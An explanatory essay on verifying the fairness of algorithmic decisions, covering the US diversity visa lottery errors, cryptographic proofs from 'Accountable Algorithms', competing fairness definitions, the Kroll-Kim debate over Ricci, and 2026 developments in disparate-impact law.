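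The 2012 lottery failed because the code didn't shuffle the entries, not because of any of these tricks. A proof that the department ran its code faithfully would not have revealed the error. Only the redesign's audit, in which an oversight body checks that the code follows the statute, could have caught it. The commitment might have helped indirectly. If managers had published a commitment to the old program before entries opened, they could not have quietly replaced it in November.

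Two simpler precautions would have worked better. The department could have published the ranking code, because the rule is already public and knowing it doesn't help anyone win. It could also have run the program twice on the same invented entries, using a different seed each time. If 100,000 out of 15 million entries win, two fair draws should share less than 1% of their winners, but the faulty program would have picked the same entries both times.

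### The errors of 2025

The department made new mistakes in the lottery for 2026 visas. According to the State Department's *Update on Diversity Visa (DV) Program 2026* (2025), its website may have told "a small number" of entrants from Cuba that they had won. Cubans could not take part that year because more than 50,000 had immigrated in the previous five years. A proof that the department ran the code it had committed to would not have revealed this error if that code failed to exclude Cuba. But the department could also have tried to prove that no selected entry listed an ineligible country. If the Cuban entries were on the list of winners, that proof would have failed, exposing the error before the results went out.

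In the same notice, the department warned that some results for Great Britain and its dependent areas might have been wrong, and asked entrants to check again. It didn't explain whether the problem was in the draw or only on the website. If the list of winners was right and the website misreported it, each entrant would have needed proof that the result on the screen matched the committed result for their entry, because a proof about the draw would not have covered what the website displayed.

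### Where the lottery stands

In December 2025 the State Department stopped issuing diversity visas, citing a shooting at Brown University and the killing of an MIT professor. It resumed on 28 August 2026 to comply with a court order, according to the law firm Fragomen's *State Department to Resume Diversity Visa Issuance* (2026). The 2026 winners then had about a month before their eligibility ran out.

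Registration for 2027 is more than a year late. On 14 October 2026 a federal judge ordered the department to open it by 1 November, but an appeals court suspended the order on 29 October. Rahman (2026) reported in *Green Card Update* that the appeal judges thought the law firm behind the case probably had no right to sue. They added that they did not endorse the department's inaction, which was "effectively canceling" the programme. A Russian lawyer in Los Angeles who wants to enter the lottery filed a new suit on 1 November, when registration had still not opened (Rahman, 2026).

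There is no public sign that the State Department has adopted any part of the redesign. In *Changes to Entry Period for 2027 Diversity Visa (DV) Program* (2025), the department announced "certain changes" to the entry process without describing them. The passport and fee requirements that followed apply to applicants, not to the draw.

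## Can the same proofs show that a learned rule is fair?

For the State Department's visa lottery, the law defines a fair draw as a random one. No statute defines a fair hiring or lending rule so exactly, and when a machine-learning system derives the rule from data, no official has written it down. Kroll and colleagues extend their protocol to such rules by adding an examination algorithm, a program that checks whether a decision policy has a stated property. The operator publishes the examination algorithm but keeps the committed policy secret. The operator then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the examination algorithm, run on the committed policy, would report that the policy has the property.

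A simple property of this kind is that the policy never uses a certain input, such as race or medical status. The examination algorithm can be a verification tool or an ordinary software test. The zero-knowledge proof is equally valid in both cases, so an outsider has to read the examination algorithm to learn how much the proof establishes.

### Reversing the recorded gender

"Accountable Algorithms" suggests, in a footnote, a way to test whether gender changes a decision. The software computes each decision twice, once with the person's recorded gender and once with the opposite one, and checks that the results match. It does this for every decision it makes, so nobody has to choose test cases from the countless possible ones.

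Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company whose model has learned to accept anyone who stayed in previous jobs for at least four years on average.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 600 (60%) | 300 (30%) |
| Decisions that change when the gender is reversed | 0 | 0 |

The company could publish a valid proof that gender never affects a decision, even though its rule accepts men twice as often as women. The test changes only the gender entry in a woman's file and leaves her job history the same. Kroll and colleagues give job tenure as an example of a proxy, a factor that stands in for membership of a group. Some women leave jobs to have children, which lowers women's average tenure.

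Proxies are hard to remove because they often also carry useful information. A postcode can indicate race, but it can also reflect local policies that a lender has good reason to consider. Kroll and colleagues think the case against using a proxy is clearer when other inputs would work just as well and do less harm to the group.

Blindness to an attribute can also cause mistakes. A social network looking for fake accounts might treat a unique name as suspicious, because most of its users come from European cultures where many people share names. Unique names are common in some Native American cultures, so the network would wrongly flag more of their members. A rule that considered whether a name came from a minority culture could correct for this.

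### Equal rates

An examination algorithm could instead compare selection rates, and the company with the tenure rule would fail that test. Computer scientists call equal selection rates statistical parity. Kroll and colleagues consider this standard inadequate as well, because it ignores which members of each group the rule selects. An employer could interview 20% of minority applicants and 20% of the rest, but pick only unqualified people from the minority. It would meet the standard without hiring any minority applicants. A model trained on those interviews would predict that minority candidates do badly.

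Comparing error rates doesn't settle the matter either. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University, points out in the main published reply to the article that common definitions of fairness conflict when groups behave differently on average. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, uses the example of predicting parole violations. With invented numbers, a tool that catches 80% of future violators in each group, and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else, gives these results:

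| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Future violators | 500 | 200 |
| Violators flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Others flagged by mistake | 100 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 50% |

The tool's false positive and false negative rates are the same for both groups, but half of its flags against women are wrong. It can't keep those rates equal and also make its flags equally reliable for both groups unless it never flags anyone by mistake. Kim goes too far in writing that meeting one of three standards (equally reliable predictions, equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates) rules out the other two, since this tool meets the last two together.

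### Fairness through awareness

Kroll and colleagues give most attention to a condition that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 under the name "fairness through awareness". It requires a rule to treat similar people similarly. For every two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here M(x) is the probability of each possible outcome for person x under the rule M. D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are, and d measures how different the people are for the purpose of the decision. If two applicants differ by 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of acceptance, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

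The tenure rule breaks this condition at its cut-off. It accepts an applicant with an average tenure of 4 years and rejects one with 3.9, so their chances of acceptance differ by 1, the maximum. The company could comply by making the chance of acceptance rise gradually with tenure, which means deciding some cases partly at random.

Even then, the result depends on the measure d. Take a man and a woman with the same skills, one of whom left a job to look after a child. If d counts the shorter tenure as a real difference in suitability, the rule may give them different chances; otherwise it must give them the same chance. The formula doesn't determine which measure is right, so someone has to choose, and Kroll and colleagues leave the choice between notions of fairness to policymakers rather than engineers. They say the measure must capture every relevant feature, which may include gender or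 minority status.

Most techniques for making a learned rule fair need data on the protected groups, at least while engineers are designing the system. US credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about their race. A lender that obeys them can prove that its model doesn't use race but lacks the data to prove that it accepts people of different races at equal rates. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that using the techniques in such cases would require a policy change.

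### Proofs about a trained model

An operator could prove three different claims about a learned rule. A proof of inference shows that the committed model produced a particular decision from a particular file, as in the basic protocol. A proof of training shows that the operator obtained the model by running a stated learning procedure on committed data. A proof of fairness shows that the finished model passes an examination algorithm.

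Kroll and colleagues suggest certifying the learning procedure when nobody can specify the rule in advance. Engineers can, for instance, duplicate training examples from an under-represented group or penalise the model during training for unfair behaviour. But a proof that the procedure was followed doesn't show that the training data was fair. Kroll and colleagues cite a hospital whose program for sorting medical school applicants learned from earlier decisions that had disfavoured women and racial minorities. Such a proof would have confirmed that the program had learned from those decisions, even though they were biased.

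The amount of arithmetic differs greatly among the three. Suppose a small model has a million adjustable numbers and uses each once per decision.

| Claim | Runs of the model | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | 1 | 1 million |
| One decision is the same with the gender reversed | 2 | 2 million |
| Selection rates for 2,000 applicants | 2,000 | 2 billion |
| Training: 50 passes over 2,000 past files | 100,000, each with about three times the usual work | 300 billion |

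These rough counts measure the work inside the model, not the time needed to prove it. Proving a calculation takes far more work than doing it, so a proof of training is likely to be the hardest to produce. An operator can skip that proof if the aim is only to show how the finished model behaves, because the selection rates for a given model don't depend on how it was trained. But if the model keeps learning after each decision, every new version needs its own commitment and proof.

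An operator that picks the test files can pick people on whom its model looks fair. Testing the model on the committed files of all actual applicants would prevent this, as would letting a reviewer choose the files after the operator has committed to the model.

### Leaving room for later review

All these proofs need an exact definition of fairness, and the law rarely supplies one. According to Kroll and colleagues, legislators sometimes leave a term open because they recognise a problem without knowing the best solution, and want others to experiment. US courts then settle the meaning case by case. This conflicts with how programmers usually work, since they judge a program's correctness only by whether it meets its specification.

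Kroll and colleagues therefore advise engineers to build systems that meet today's specification and that a court can review later. A commitment helps with later review. If a court decides in 2030 what a statute requires, a reviewer can write a new examination algorithm and run it on the policy that an agency committed to in 2026. The agency must have kept the policy, the files and the opening keys, and recorded the facts that the new test needs. If it never recorded gender, no later program can reliably compare the rates for men and women.

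In the meantime, programmers fill the gaps, and their choices apply to everyone the system assesses. Kroll and colleagues warn lawmakers against leaving these choices to programmers, who aren't accountable to voters and may know little about the policy. They suggest that agencies publish guidance for developers, and that statutes combine a broad standard with a few narrow properties that developers must be able to prove. They also suggest expiry dates, so that somebody has to reconsider the software.

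### Bias from outside the code

Kim accepts much of this but argues that design cannot guarantee a fair system, because bias often comes from the society that produces the data. She mainly criticizes a remedy the article proposes for hiring models that underrate women. The employer would hire some low-scoring candidates at random, track their performance and update the model with the results.

Hiring some applicants at random can correct a model that is mistaken about how well women would do. But the employer may measure performance by strength when the job depends more on dexterity, or rely on the ratings of prejudiced supervisors. Women may also perform worse because they get less mentoring or because colleagues harass them. In any of these cases, hiring more women at random would give the model more misleading evidence. Supervisors also must not know which employees were picked at random,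 because knowing could bias their ratings.

Kim makes a similar objection to fairness through awareness. Everyone may agree that leadership matters for a job, but if managers rate men's leadership too generously, a rule that treats people with similar ratings alike will pass on the error. She concludes that an employer has to audit its system's effects on actual groups of people.

Kim's examples make a strong case that design is not enough. They don't show that auditing will find the cause, and she concedes that it can't pinpoint when and how discrimination occurs. Her proposal is also more compatible with the article's tools than the exchange suggests. An examination algorithm could do the audit by counting the committed decisions for each group, and a proof would let outsiders trust the count without seeing anybody's file. Kroll and colleagues don't reject auditing, but they argue that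 operators can't rely on it alone, partly because US law may prevent operators from acting on what they find.

### The dispute over Ricci

That legal claim rests on the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven had tested firefighters for promotion, and minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates. The city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit. Firefighters who would have been promoted sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination.

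Title VII covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination or applying different rules to different groups. Disparate impact is a neutral rule's unequal effects on a protected group, which are unlawful unless the employer can justify them. The Court held that the city had committed disparate treatment by rejecting the test results because of race. The city lacked the "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, which it needed to excuse the rejection.

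Kroll and colleagues infer from *Ricci* that users of algorithms may be unable to correct discrimination after the fact and so should design for fairness from the start. Kim replies that *Ricci* concerned harm to identifiable people who had relied on the announced test. They had three months to prepare, and Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, paid someone to record the study materials. Applicants don't prepare this way for a secret hiring model. In Kim's view, *Ricci* wouldn't stop a call centre from changing its model for future applicants if it found that the model was rejecting too many minority applicants.

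Both sides rely on the same passage, in which the Court lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. Kroll and colleagues read it as supporting careful initial design. Kim argues that it must also cover redesigning a test before its next use.

Kim's reading is better on future changes, and lower courts have tended to agree. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), a white officer had the top score on a promotion exam that the city then replaced. A federal appeals court rejected his claim, even assuming that the city partly wanted more racially balanced results. In *Carroll v. City of Mount Vernon* (2010), a court let a city delay a promotion while its lawyers reviewed complaints from minority firefighters, although a white candidate's place on the list expired in the meantime. But neither case involved an algorithm, and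 Buffalo had spent more than a year preparing to revise its exam. An employer that changes its model as soon as it sees the racial breakdown is in a less certain legal position.

The article's argument is stronger for decisions already made. If the call centre withdrew job offers and rescored the same applicants with a new model, its situation would look much more like New Haven's.

The article's broader reading also conflicts with its own advice. Kroll and colleagues say that investigations of fairness should always be open to later review, but such a review would achieve little if the law barred the operator from changing a rule that failed it. Kim's reading removes most of the conflict because it lets the operator commit to a better policy for the next round, even if the old decisions have to stand.

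### Disparate-impact law in 2026

The statute still sets out a three-step test for disparate impact under Title VII:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes unequal results for a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

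A woman rejected under the tenure rule could use the 60% and 30% figures for the first step. The company might answer that people who stayed in past jobs are less likely to leave. She could then propose a rule that ignores career breaks for childcare, and show that it predicts departures equally well and accepts more women.

The federal government has largely turned against disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that its guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based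 on race. Under this opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and selection tests are presumed to be related to the job. The worker must prove that an alternative is equally effective, and loses if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

The Office of Legal Counsel also reads *Ricci* more broadly than Kim does. It treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. If courts adopted this view, it would put Kim's call centre at legal risk, and it could do the same to an employer that followed the article's advice and designed for more equal results from the start.

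The opinion has limited legal force. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) explains that it leaves Title VII unchanged and that workers can still sue. The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact* by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, and a later administration could reverse it. Even so, the EEOC's proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

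Private lawsuits therefore matter more, and algorithms could make them easier to win. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Yunsieg Kim and Eisler (2026) point out that a lawyer can rerun a model with altered inputs, which is impossible with a manager's judgment. The Supreme Court rejected a huge class action against Walmart in 2011 because thousands of managers had made their own decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, a court in 2025 treated an AI screening system as a "unified policy" and gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action.

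Kim and Eisler also expect opacity to hurt employers, who will struggle to justify a model they can't explain. That is plausible under the older reading of business necessity, but much less plausible if courts presume that selection tests are job-related.

Kim and Eisler see lack of information as the main obstacle. Rejected applicants often don't know that an algorithm assessed them, and they see only their own result. Kim and Eisler want employers to report their algorithms' outcomes by protected group, modelled on a form that large employers have filed since 1966, counting their staff by race and sex. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose abolishing that form. The form counts employees, not applicants, so it would not have revealed the selection rates in the tenure example.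 A report on outcomes would have revealed them, and the employer could attach a proof that the figures matched its committed decisions.
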